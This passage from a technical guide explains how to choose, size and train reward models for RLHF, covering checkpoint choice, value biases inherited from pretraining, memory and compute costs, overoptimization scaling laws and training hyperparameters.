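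Malik and colleagues do not establish the cause. One possibility is the scale of the scores. PPO weighs the score against the KL penalty, so the policy changes less when a reward model's scores are closer together. The team repeated the mismatched runs with β at 0.0325 instead of 0.05 and the gap remained, but that is a narrow range. Another possibility is that the reward models from Llama Instruct score the policy's early responses accurately but become less accurate as the policy changes. This would explain why they did best at choosing among 16 responses, all of which came from the unchanged SFT model.

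The evidence comes from three mismatched reward models and one policy. Every reward model tested used the policy's tokenizer, so the experiment does not show how a Qwen reward model would perform with a Llama policy.

Malik and colleagues also had their reward models rank responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models ranked responses from their own starting model, or its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models did. The effect persisted when the team grouped the reward models by preference data. It should matter little in PPO, where the policy writes all the responses to a prompt, but it could bias the selection when a developer uses a reward model to filter data from several language models.

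### Values inherited from pretraining

The starting checkpoint can also affect which values a reward model favours. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten public reward models, including ArmoRM. Six were built from Llama and four from Google's Gemma. They gave each model 54 variations of a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half of them about the worst thing instead, and recorded how it ranked possible one-word answers.

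They sorted the answers with a psychology dictionary that covers two kinds of value. Agency words, such as "success" and "freedom", concern a person's own goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. On the question about the best thing, reward models built from Llama ranked agency words higher than those built from Gemma did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. On the question about the worst thing, both differences reversed.

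The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43 in Cohen's d, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. If both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, a d of 0.4 means that a random member of the higher group scores higher than a random member of the lower one about 61% of the time. For Gemma reward models, the top ten answers to the positive questions included an average of 5 communion words and no agency words. For Llama reward models, the averages were 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, so they also favoured communion, but less strongly.

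Three of the four Gemma models have 27 billion parameters and all the Llama models have 8 billion or fewer, so this first comparison can't separate the effect of family from that of size. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B, with identical preference data and settings. On the Skywork data, the gap between the two narrowed for about the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. On another dataset, they varied the amount of data from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs. The gap shrank with more data and was largely gone at roughly 100,000 pairs. A reward model from Qwen 2.5 3B leaned towards communion even more than Gemma's, and no amount of data tested closed its gap with the other two.

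These models were trained with LoRA, which limits how much training can change the body's weights. Full fine-tuning on the same data might erase more of the difference.

The same leanings appear in the language models before any reward training, including the pretrained versions. To compare two language models, Christian and colleagues scored each possible answer as

½ (p + q) (log q − log p)

where p is the probability that the Gemma model gives the answer and q is the probability that the Llama model gives it. The first factor keeps answers that neither model would ever give from dominating. An answer that rises from p = 0.1 to q = 0.6 scores 0.63, while one that rises from a billionth to a millionth scores almost nothing, although its probability grew by a much larger factor. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 models with Gemma 2 models, and the gap mostly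 grew with model size. Moving to a larger checkpoint in the same family is therefore unlikely to remove the leaning.

One-word answers are an unusual test. Preference data consist mostly of longer responses, so training on them does little to shape the scores of single words, and the checkpoint's own tendencies can influence those scores more. Christian and colleagues measured only scores and trained no policy, so it is unknown how much the bias would change a chatbot's answers.

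Their finding weighs against the advice to match the policy. A reward model from the policy's own family probably shares its leanings, and the KL penalty keeps the policy close to where it started, so neither would correct a value the policy learned in pretraining. A developer who wants to change such a value has to include comparisons about it in the preference data.

### Choosing among several checkpoints

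With several checkpoints at hand, a developer can proceed as follows:

1. Decide what the scores are for. For reinforcement learning, take the policy's own SFT checkpoint as the default, and add later checkpoints from the same post-training line. For best-of-N sampling or data filtering, include the strongest chat models from any family.
2. Drop any candidate that lacks knowledge the policy has, for example because its pretraining data end earlier or barely cover the policy's main language.
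3. Train a reward model from each remaining candidate on the full preference data. Give every candidate the same set of learning rates and several random seeds.
4. Compare pairwise accuracy on held-out responses from the policy, separately for each subject that matters. Use fresh data for the final figure.
5. Score pairs of responses that differ mainly in a value the developer cares about, such as independence against loyalty, and check whether the candidates disagree.
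6. For reinforcement learning, run a short PPO trial with the best two or three candidates. Have people or independent tests judge the resulting policies, since scores from different reward models are not comparable.

Suppose the policy is Tulu 3 8B SFT and the reward model could start from either that checkpoint or Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Based on the results of Malik and colleagues, Llama Instruct would be more accurate in step 4, and a developer who only wants to pick the best of 16 responses could stop there. The SFT checkpoint would do better in the PPO trial in step 6. If there is no budget for a trial, the SFT checkpoint is the safer choice for reinforcement learning because it is the policy's own.

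## How large the reward model should be relative to the policy

The starting checkpoint determines the reward model's size, since the scalar head adds almost no parameters. That size doesn't have to match the policy's, because the reward model takes finished text as input and can score text from a larger or smaller policy.

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT policies with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters and used a single 6-billion-parameter reward model for all of them. The reward model was 4.6 times as large as the smallest policy and one twenty-ninth the size of the largest. Using the same reward model throughout made it easier to see how the policy's size affected the results.

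OpenAI also trained reward models with 175 billion parameters for InstructGPT, and the paper gives two reasons for not using them. They could reach a lower validation loss, but their training was less stable, which made them worse starting points for the value function, which was copied from the reward model. They also made PPO need far more compute. Reward models with 6 billion parameters trained reliably over a wide range of learning rates and, in preliminary experiments, led to equally strong policies. The paper gives no figures for the instability or the comparison of policies.

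A small reward model was evidently enough to improve a much larger policy, since labellers preferred InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter SFT model 73.4% of the time. This may be because recognising the better of two answers takes less ability than writing it.

The training setup, rather than the model's size, probably caused the instability. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 team later trained a 340-billion-parameter reward model that scored higher on RewardBench than their 70-billion-parameter one, although the two were built from different language models.

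### What a larger reward model costs

PPO uses four networks: the policy, a frozen reference copy for the KL penalty, the reward model and the value function. For the largest InstructGPT policy, they add up to

175 + 175 + 6 + 6 = 362 billion parameters.

With a reward model and value function of 175 billion parameters each, the total would be 700 billion. At two bytes per parameter, the weights would take 1,400 GB, compared with 724 GB for a total of 362 billion parameters.

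Training needs more memory than the weights alone. PPO updates the policy and the value function, so each needs gradients and optimizer state as well. Ouyang and colleagues used 16-bit weights with 32-bit master copies, and the Adam optimizer, which keeps two running averages for every weight. Assuming 16-bit gradients and 32-bit averages, each trained parameter takes

2 (weight) + 2 (gradient) + 4 (master copy) + 8 (two averages) = 16 bytes.

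A frozen parameter takes only 2 bytes. The table gives the memory in gigabytes for a 175-billion-parameter policy, excluding the activations stored during training.

| Network | Bytes per parameter | 6B reward model and value function | 175B reward model and value function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 16 | 2,800 | 2,800 |
| Reference copy | 2 | 350 | 350 |
| Reward model | 2 | 12 | 350 |
| Value function | 16 | 96 | 2,800 |
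| Total | | 3,258 | 6,300 |

The larger networks nearly double the memory, and the value function accounts for 2,704 of the extra 3,042 GB. The reward model adds only the other 338 GB because PPO never updates it. Pairing a 175-billion-parameter reward model with a 6-billion-parameter value function would bring the total to 3,596 GB, 10% more than with two small networks, though the value function would then need a different starting checkpoint.

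Computation follows a similar pattern. As a rule of thumb, running a network takes about 2 arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and training it takes about 6. The policy and the value function are each run and trained, so they take 8 each. The reference copy and the reward model are only run, so they take 2 each. For the 175-billion-parameter policy, the total is 1,810 billion operations per token with the two small networks, 2,148 billion with only the reward model enlarged, and 3,500 billion with both enlarged. In practice, a large reward model adds less time than its share of the operations, because it processes a whole response at once while the policy has to generate it token by token.

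Some newer algorithms, such as group relative policy optimization (GRPO), have no value function. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and compares each response's score with the group's average. Without a value function, moving from a 6-billion-parameter reward model to a 175-billion-parameter one raises the memory in the table from 3,162 GB to 3,500 GB, an increase of 11%. InstructGPT's argument that a small reward model saves computing resources is therefore much weaker with GRPO than with PPO.

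Frozen networks can also stay off the GPUs when they are not in use. Huang and colleagues moved the reward model and the reference policy to the CPU when they ran PPO with a 6.9-billion-parameter model on eight H100 GPUs.

### Accuracy and size

Larger reward models usually predict preferences better when trained on the same data. Huang and colleagues trained reward models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the same comparisons of summaries, and validation accuracy rose with size. The validation set was demanding because its summaries came from 241 pairings of language models and other sources, compared with 47 in the training set.

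As noted earlier, the accuracy of Nikulkov's standard Qwen3 reward models rose by 1.6 to 1.7 points with each doubling in size from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

Disagreement between labellers limits how accurately a reward model can predict their choices. InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward models predicted the choices of the labellers who supplied their training data with 72.4% accuracy, while those labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The closeness of these figures doesn't mean the reward models had reached the limit.

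If a share q of labellers prefers the more popular response in a pair, two random labellers agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². A perfect reward model always picks the popular response, so it matches a random labeller with probability q. If every pair were equally contentious, 72.6% agreement would imply that a perfect reward model matches labellers 83.6% of the time. If labellers were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, it would match them only 72.6% of the time. The maximum accuracy lies between these two figures, assuming that the agreement rate and the reward model's accuracy come from similar comparisons. A larger reward model could have gained at most about 11 points, and possibly almost nothing.

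A larger reward model doesn't make up for a very small dataset. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on varying amounts of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, models of every size did little better than chance. With more data, all of them improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster. The larger models did not need much less data to pass this threshold, although they note that some of OpenAI's internal results contradict this. Going through the same data four times instead of once did not help, but four times as much new data did.

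Better data can also outweigh a large difference in size. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) presents eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, trained on 40 million preference pairs, 26 million of them curated. People checked part of the data, and language models guided by those judgements handled the rest. The 1.7-billion-parameter model had a higher average score over seven benchmarks than the best earlier 70-billion-parameter reward model. The 8-billion-parameter model came first among open reward models on all seven.

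This comparison shows that a reward model's parameter count is a poor guide to its quality unless the training data are the same. The 70-billion-parameter model was trained on different data, so the comparison does not show that size has stopped mattering. The 8-billion-parameter model's first place on every benchmark suggests that size still helps within the series.

### Effect on the trained policy

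As with the choice of checkpoint, a more accurate reward model does not always produce a better policy. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this with a 13-billion-parameter policy, Tulu 2 13B. They built reward models from the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Tulu 2 models and trained each size separately on UltraFeedback and on a mixture of UltraFeedback and five other datasets, including one for maths.

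The table gives each reward model's RewardBench score and the policy's average score when the reward model picked the best of several responses. The last three columns are for policies after PPO: accuracy on GSM8K (school maths problems), win rate on AlpacaEval 2 (general instructions), and the average over all 11 benchmarks.

| Reward model | Data | RewardBench | Best-of-N | GSM8K | AlpacaEval 2 | Average after PPO |
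|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B | UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 70B | UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 13B | Mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B | Mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

The larger reward models were clearly better at picking responses, raising the best-of-N average by 4.2 points when trained on UltraFeedback and 2.3 points when trained on the mixture. After PPO, the gains in the overall average were only 0.6 and 0.2 points. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on the mixture had the highest RewardBench score of the four reward models but produced the policy with the lowest average.

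Some individual benchmarks improved more. When trained on UltraFeedback, the larger reward model raised GSM8K accuracy by 5 points and barely changed the AlpacaEval 2 win rate. When trained on the mixture, it raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate and barely changed GSM8K accuracy. Because the benchmark that improved depended on the training data, neither gain is reliable evidence of the general effect of a larger reward model. All four PPO runs also took their prompts from UltraFeedback, which may have favoured the reward models trained only on that dataset.

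Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, found a more consistent benefit. They trained reward models with 9 and 32 billion parameters using nearly the same recipe, then used each to train a 9-billion-parameter policy, GLM4-9B. They trained the reward models with the Bradley–Terry loss on preference pairs and a classification loss on maths and programming answers labelled right or wrong. The table gives the policy's average score on five benchmarks of maths, science, programming and general knowledge. The average was 50.7 before reinforcement learning.

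| Algorithm | Responses per prompt | 9B reward model | 32B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 4 | 52.3 | 53.5 |
| GRPO | 4 | 52.0 | 53.6 |
| PPO | 16 | 53.0 | 53.6 |
| GRPO | 16 | 53.1 | 53.9 |

The larger reward model did better in all four comparisons, by 0.6 to 1.6 points. Different score scales are unlikely to explain this, because the training program subtracted the mean from the scores of each prompt's responses and divided by their standard deviation.

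A larger reward model was also a better use of computation than sampling more responses. By the rule of thumb above, GRPO with four responses per prompt takes 432 billion operations per token position with the 9-billion-parameter reward model and 616 billion with the larger one. Sixteen responses with the smaller reward model take 1,728 billion. With just over a third of that computation, the policy trained with the larger reward model and four responses scored 53.6, against 53.1 for the smaller model and sixteen responses. Half a point could be chance, but the reduction in computation is large even if the two policies are equally good.

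The larger reward model helped most consistently on maths, science and programming. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, PPO with the larger reward model and 16 responses lowered the policy's score from 71.4 before training to 69.4. On AlignBench, a Chinese-language test of general assistance, the smaller reward model was clearly better. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger one may have fitted noise in the preference data. This would fit the difference between tasks, since preference labels vary from person to person, whereas a maths answer is usually either right or wrong.

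In their experiments too, the larger gains in best-of-N sampling did not fully carry over to PPO, where the policy can move towards text that the reward model scores wrongly.

### Larger policies with the same reward model

Hou and colleagues also kept the reward model fixed and varied the size of the policy. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, reinforcement learning improved the average score on three reasoning benchmarks by 4.4 points for a 9-billion-parameter policy but only 1.9 points for one with 200 billion.

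The gains also shrank with policy size when the reward model had 200 billion parameters, so the ratio between the two sizes is probably not the main cause. Larger policies start with higher scores and have fewer mistakes left to correct. The smaller reward model may still have been too small to guide a policy six times its size.

Gao and colleagues had seen the same pattern in 2022 with policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, where the larger policy started out better and gained less. They also tested whether the larger policy exploited the reward model's errors faster, which would be a stronger reason to scale the reward model with the policy. The answer depends on how they measured overoptimization.

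### Overoptimization and size

Measuring overoptimization with human labels would have required a huge number of them, so Gao and colleagues instead used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard of quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the team trained smaller proxy reward models on 90% of these labels. They then trained policies against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

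Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one. The gold score, measured from the initial policy's average, followed

R(d) = d (α − β d) for best-of-N sampling, and

R(d) = d (α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficient α describes how quickly quality rises at first, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors eat into the gain. Each formula has its own values of α and β. Setting the derivative to zero gives the point where quality peaks:

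| Method | Distance d at the peak | Gold score at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | α / (2β) | α² / (4β) |
| Reinforcement learning | e^(α/β − 1) | β e^(α/β − 1) |

With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the data at 90,000 comparisons, β fell steadily as the reward model grew. In reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every reward model size, so a larger reward model helped only by lowering β.

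Even a small change in β can matter a lot in reinforcement learning. Suppose, using invented coefficients, that α = 1 and β = 0.4. The gold score then peaks at 1.8, when d = 4.5 (a KL divergence of 20). If a larger reward model lowers β to 0.3, the peak rises to 3.1 and moves to a KL divergence of 106. A modest gain in robustness can therefore allow much longer training.

In best-of-N sampling, a larger reward model may matter less because the KL divergence grows slowly with N. It equals log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 for 16 responses and 5.9 for 1,000. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, quality peaks at a KL divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 responses. Sampling 16 responses stays far below this peak, although a larger reward model's smaller β would still raise quality a little.

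Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-N using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it also fit the data when they checked it with up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold near d = 0, where its slope would be infinite.

When the 1.2- and 6-billion-parameter policies were trained against a proxy reward model with only 12 million parameters, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The results were similar with a 3-billion-parameter proxy. In these experiments, a larger policy did not overoptimize more, even when it was 500 times as large as the reward model.

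This is the most direct evidence that a reward model need not grow with its policy, but it covers only two policy sizes. All the models belonged to the GPT-3 family, so the proxies may have shared more of the gold model's blind spots than they would share of people's. Gao and colleagues warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the formulas may fail for policies that can. Policies have become far more capable since 2022, so the finding may not hold for current ones.

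At a given KL divergence, policies trained with different KL penalties had about the same gold score. The penalty therefore had the same effect as stopping training early, and was not a substitute for a better reward model. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

### How data limit the benefit

A larger reward model can only learn from the comparisons it has. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on how much a policy can gain from M comparisons. In their simplified model, the quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and only a share p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. If the KL divergence from the original policy is at most K, then

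average gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The second term in the minimum comes from the number of responses the data cover. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a prompt, and the expected maximum of n normal draws grows roughly as √(2 log n). The formula also suggests how far to let the policy drift, because once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), more drift cannot raise the limit. Ten times as many comparisons raise this threshold by only about 2.3.

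The limit holds for a reward model of any size, but size may still matter. The idealized model treats every response as independent, so a comparison gives no information about responses that weren't compared. A real reward model generalizes from the responses in its training data to new ones, and a larger one may do this better.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the amount of training data affects proxy reward models, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies built from Qwen3 base models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each with a scalar head. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and measured the highest gold score that each reached with up to 8,192 responses per prompt. At every size, this peak score closely followed a + b√(log M), where M is the number of comparisons and a and b are constants fitted separately for each size.

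For the smallest proxy, a formula with log M in place of √(log M) fitted about equally well, so the exact form is uncertain. Both formulas imply diminishing returns. Under the square-root formula, doubling the data from 300,000 to 600,000 comparisons would add about 9% of the gain from the experiment's full 500-fold increase in data.

The relationship held at all three sizes, so using a larger proxy did not prevent diminishing returns. It also held when the team gave high-scoring responses more weight, in proportion to e^(score × constant), which approximates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. However, they did not train any policies, and they list policy training as future work.

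### Choosing a size on a fixed budget

The policy experiments by Gao, Ivison and Hou and their colleagues date from 2022 to 2024. *Skywork-Reward-V2* shows that small reward models have become much better since then. Hou and colleagues saw the most consistent benefit from a larger reward model on maths and programming tasks, but developers now train policies on many of these tasks by checking the answers automatically. For a policy trained this way, the reward model mostly has to judge responses that a program cannot check, and the evidence that size helps there is weaker.

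A developer can start by working out which sizes are affordable. Let P, R and V be the sizes of the policy, the reward model and the value function in billions of parameters. Under the assumptions above, reinforcement learning needs about

18P + 2R + 16V gigabytes of memory, before activations, and

10P + 2R + 8V billion operations per token.

The table applies these formulas to an 8-billion-parameter policy.

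| Reward model | Value function | Memory (GB) | Billion operations per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | None | 147 | 83 |
| 8B | None | 160 | 96 |
| 70B | None | 284 | 220 |
| 8B | 8B | 288 | 160 |
| 70B | 8B | 412 | 284 |
| 70B | 70B | 1,404 | 780 |

Eight 80 GB GPUs provide 640 GB, which is enough for every option except the last if the activations also fit. A 70-billion-parameter reward model can therefore be used with this policy if the value function stays small or the algorithm doesn't use one.

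For a small policy, a reward model of about the same size is a reasonable default. It takes little extra compute, and the policy's SFT checkpoint is already available as a starting point. For a policy with hundreds of billions of parameters, InstructGPT is a precedent for using a much smaller reward model.

Before paying for a larger reward model, the developer should check whether more data would help more. One way is to train the default size once on half of the comparisons and once on all of them, train the next size up on all of them, and compare the validation losses. If doubling the data lowers the loss more than increasing the size does, buying more comparisons is probably better, depending on what they cost. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size and the amount of data they were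 trained on.

New comparisons should cover new prompts where possible. On maths problems, Hou and colleagues found that adding prompts improved a reward model more than adding the same number of responses to existing prompts. Collecting comparisons of the policy's outputs during training can also reduce overoptimization. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the training into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final gold score by β d log k. They did not test this, and the calculation assumes that α and β stay the same across rounds.

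If the larger reward model has a clearly lower loss, a short reinforcement-learning trial, like the one for choosing a checkpoint, can show whether the policy benefits.

Best-of-N sampling needs a separate calculation because the reward model runs every time a user asks a question. Generating a response with an 8-billion-parameter policy takes about 16 billion operations per token, and scoring it takes another 140 billion with a 70-billion-parameter reward model or 16 billion with an 8-billion-parameter one. Generating and scoring 16 responses with the larger reward model therefore takes about as much computation as 78 with the smaller one. However, the extra responses take longer to generate than to score, and they give the smaller reward model more chances to pick a bad response that it overrates. A developer can choose between the two setups by having people compare their winning responses.

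## Training the reward model and checking the result

After choosing a checkpoint and a size, the developer trains the head and the body together. Each update works as in the earlier example with a single preference pair, except that the program averages the loss over a batch of pairs.

Training starts with a random head on a pretrained body, so the first updates move hidden states along a random direction unrelated to quality. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, cite a theoretical result that a random head can distort what the body learned in pretraining and so lower accuracy on unfamiliar text. A low learning rate limits the distortion. A developer can also train the head alone briefly before unfreezing the body, so that the body's first gradients follow a more useful direction.

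### Learning rate, batches and epochs

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model for one epoch (one pass through the data). The learning rate started at 9 × 10⁻⁶ and fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of that value. Each batch held 64 prompts with four to nine ranked responses each. With about 33,000 prompts, training took about 520 updates.

All the comparisons from one prompt went into the batch together. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs. Processing these pairs together takes nine runs of the model, one per response, because each response's score is reused in all eight of its comparisons. Processing each pair separately would take 72 runs.

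Grouping the pairs from each ranking also prevented overfitting. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. Each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so one pass through shuffled pairs can use the same response in eight updates. With grouping, each response contributes to one update per pass.

A small case shows how a ranking turns into one update. Suppose a labeller ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the model scores them 0.2, 0.5 and −0.1. The three pairs have score differences of −0.3 (A over B), 0.3 (A over C) and 0.6 (B over C). Averaging the three losses gives these gradients, with the sign reversed to show the direction of the update:

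| Response | Score | Push on the score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | +0.333 |
| B | 0.5 | −0.073 |
| C | −0.1 | −0.260 |

The pushes add up to zero. B's score moves down only slightly, because the push down from losing to A and the push up from beating C nearly cancel. Dividing by the number of pairs also gives every prompt the same weight, so a ranking of nine doesn't count six times as much as a ranking of four.

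Changing the learning rate by up to 50% had little effect on InstructGPT's reward model, but training for more than one epoch clearly worsened its validation loss. On a second pass, the model already fits many of the labels, including mistaken ones, and training can lower the loss on them further by widening the gaps between scores. Suppose a model ranks 70% of held-out pairs correctly. If every gap is 0.85 points, its validation loss is 0.61. If extra training widens every gap to 3 points, accuracy stays at 70% but the loss rises to 0.95, which is worse than giving every response the same score.

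Recent recipes resemble this one. For *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA trained a 72-billion-parameter reward model from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, tried longer schedules, and got the best results from one epoch. Yuan and colleagues used two epochs in September 2026 for their models of cultural appropriateness. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025), a paper on generating text with preference-trained models, also used two. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) trained a low-rank adapter and a full scalar head for two epochs.

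| Reward model | Learning rate | Batch | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues, 6B | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | 64 prompts | 1 |
| Huang and colleagues, 1B to 6.9B | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 64 | 1 |
| Nikulkov, up to 8B | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 32 | 1 |
| *Nemotron-Cascade*, 72B | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 256 | 1 |
| Yuan and colleagues, 0.6B | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 32 pairs | 2 |
| Yuan and colleagues, 4B | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 32 pairs | 2 |
| *Alignment-Aware Decoding* | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 64 | 2 |
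| *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning*, adapter | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 16 per device | 2 |

The largest model in the table has the lowest learning rate, and the smallest has the highest. Adam-type optimizers change each weight by roughly the learning rate per step, whatever the model's size. A wider layer adds up more of these changes, so the same learning rate changes a larger model's outputs more.

Training for two epochs may be safer for Yuan and colleagues than for InstructGPT because their labels came from one automatic evaluator and are probably more consistent than labels from a group of people. A developer with human labels can start with one epoch, save several checkpoints during training, and keep the one with the lowest validation loss.

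### Which weights to train

The developer can train the whole model, a low-rank adapter (LoRA) and the head, or only the head. Training all of an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bytes per parameter takes about 128 GB of memory before activations. With LoRA, the frozen 16-bit weights take 16 GB, and an adapter of 50 million parameters adds 0.8 GB.

Training only the head takes even less compute, because the body has to process each text only once. A program can save the final hidden states and reuse them for every later experiment. For 100,000 preference pairs and a d of 4,096, these states take up about 1.6 GB. *Reusing Embeddings* (2025), which promotes this approach for research without GPUs, gives a typical training time of one to five minutes on a CPU.

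Yang, Ding and colleagues found that freezing the body limited accuracy. They started from Google's Gemma 2B chat model and trained on Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference pairs. With 40,000 training examples, a frozen body with a nonlinear head reached 63.9% accuracy on held-out pairs, and a trainable body reached 68.8%. With 400,000 examples, the trainable body improved to 72.1%, while the frozen one barely changed, at 63.8%. More data didn't help the frozen model because its head could not recover distinctions that the hidden states did not make accessible.

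Frozen bodies have worked better on other tasks. In *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025), which rated documents for use in pretraining, a regression head on a frozen text-embedding model outperformed training the whole network. The paper suggests that training the whole network led to overfitting or unstable optimization. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) obtained strong reward models by training a linear head on frozen vision-language representations with altered image captions as data, though the result depended on which layer supplied the representations. A pretrained model's hidden states may already represent document quality and caption accuracy clearly, while the preferences in a broad chat dataset are harder for a small head to separate.

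Freezing the body is also a better choice after reward training than before it. ArmoRM reused a body that had already been trained on preferences. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) likewise freezes the body of a trained reward model during reinforcement learning and updates only its head. The paper gives two reasons: retraining the full model between policy updates takes a lot of computation, and there is earlier evidence that retraining the last layer on a small dataset can make a network more robust.

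LoRA can match full fine-tuning, but the evidence comes from tasks similar to reward modelling. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared the two methods on an encoder that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe, using 15 random seeds for each. With tuned learning rates, LoRA scored 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07%, well within the two-point margin the researchers had set for equivalence. Tuning had raised LoRA's score by 1.88 points and lowered full fine-tuning's by 0.56. It also cut the standard deviation of LoRA's scores across seeds from 1.99 points to 0.65. Comparing the methods at untuned learning rates could therefore have made LoRA look worse because of a poor setting.

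*Tiny Reward Models* (2025) found that DoRA clearly outperformed full fine-tuning on reasoning preferences in ModernBERT encoders with 150 and 400 million parameters. DoRA is a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately. The researchers also froze the lower layers in some runs to preserve general language ability. They left testing each technique separately to later work.

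For a general chat reward model, LoRA is a sensible first choice when memory is short, as long as the developer trains all of the head's weights and searches for a good learning rate. Full fine-tuning is worth trying with hundreds of thousands of preference pairs, and its advantage should show up on held-out data.

### A language-modelling loss that protects the body

Yang, Ding and colleagues trained the body but penalized it for losing its ability to generate text. Their Generalizable Reward Model (GRM) keeps the unembedding layer and attaches a reward head to the same hidden states. The combined loss is

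L = (1 − α) L_reward + α L_text

where L_reward is the Bradley–Terry loss and α sets the weight of the text loss. In the version they recommend,

L_text = −log σ(β log π(y_chosen | x))

where π(y_chosen | x) is the probability that the unembedding layer gives the chosen response and β is a positive constant. For a long response, this probability is tiny, and the expression is close to −β log π. It then amounts to ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, scaled by β. The reward comes from the scalar head alone, so a developer can discard the unembedding layer after training.

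The text loss has a theoretical motivation. Yang, Ding and colleagues start from a reward model that has to fit the preferences while an opposing policy looks for responses that it overrates:

minimize over θ: L_reward(θ) + γ × max over π of J(θ, π)

Here θ stands for the reward model's weights, J is the policy's average score minus its KL penalty, and γ sets how much the opposing policy counts. The best policy for a given reward has an exact formula, and substituting it turns the problem into the reward loss plus two text losses, one of which is the supervised loss above. The practical method no longer requires the language-model output to match that policy, so the derivation explains the choice of loss but does not guarantee that the resulting reward model will resist exploitation.

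The table gives accuracy in percent for the Gemma 2B models. Unified-Feedback resembles the training data, while HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench are new to the models.

| Method | Training examples | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40,000 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| Three-model ensemble | 40,000 | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
| GRM, supervised text loss | 40,000 | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
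| Standard | 400,000 | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| Three-model ensemble | 400,000 | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| GRM, supervised text loss | 400,000 | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

GRM helped most when data were scarce. On both unfamiliar tests, it did better with 40,000 examples than the standard model did with 400,000. With Mistral 7B as the body and a linear reward head, cutting the dataset from 400,000 to 40,000 examples lowered the standard model's RewardBench score from 76.3 to 68.2 and GRM's from 79.5 to 78.3. With full training of Llama 3 8B on a larger dataset, GRM scored 87.0, compared with 84.7 for an existing reward model trained from the same checkpoint on the same data.

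The choice of text loss matters when there is little training data. With 40,000 examples and a linear head, a loss based on DPO without a reference model lowered Gemma's RewardBench score from 64.5 to 61.7, while a supervised loss raised it to 69.5.

During PPO, the gold score of policies trained against the standard reward models began to fall early, while the reward models' own scores kept rising. With GRM, both kept rising. The gold scores came from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on Unified-Feedback, so the test covers only exploitation that this model can detect. GRM also remained more robust when the team randomly flipped 25% of the training labels, but human errors follow patterns that random flips do not reproduce.

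### Centring the scores

The Bradley–Terry loss does not fix the zero point of the scores, so the zero point can differ widely between training runs. Huang and colleagues trained four 2.8-billion-parameter reward models that differed only in their random seed. The average validation score had a standard deviation of 2.4 points across the four models. The spread of scores within each model was much more consistent, averaging 1.36 points with a standard deviation of 0.2 across the models.

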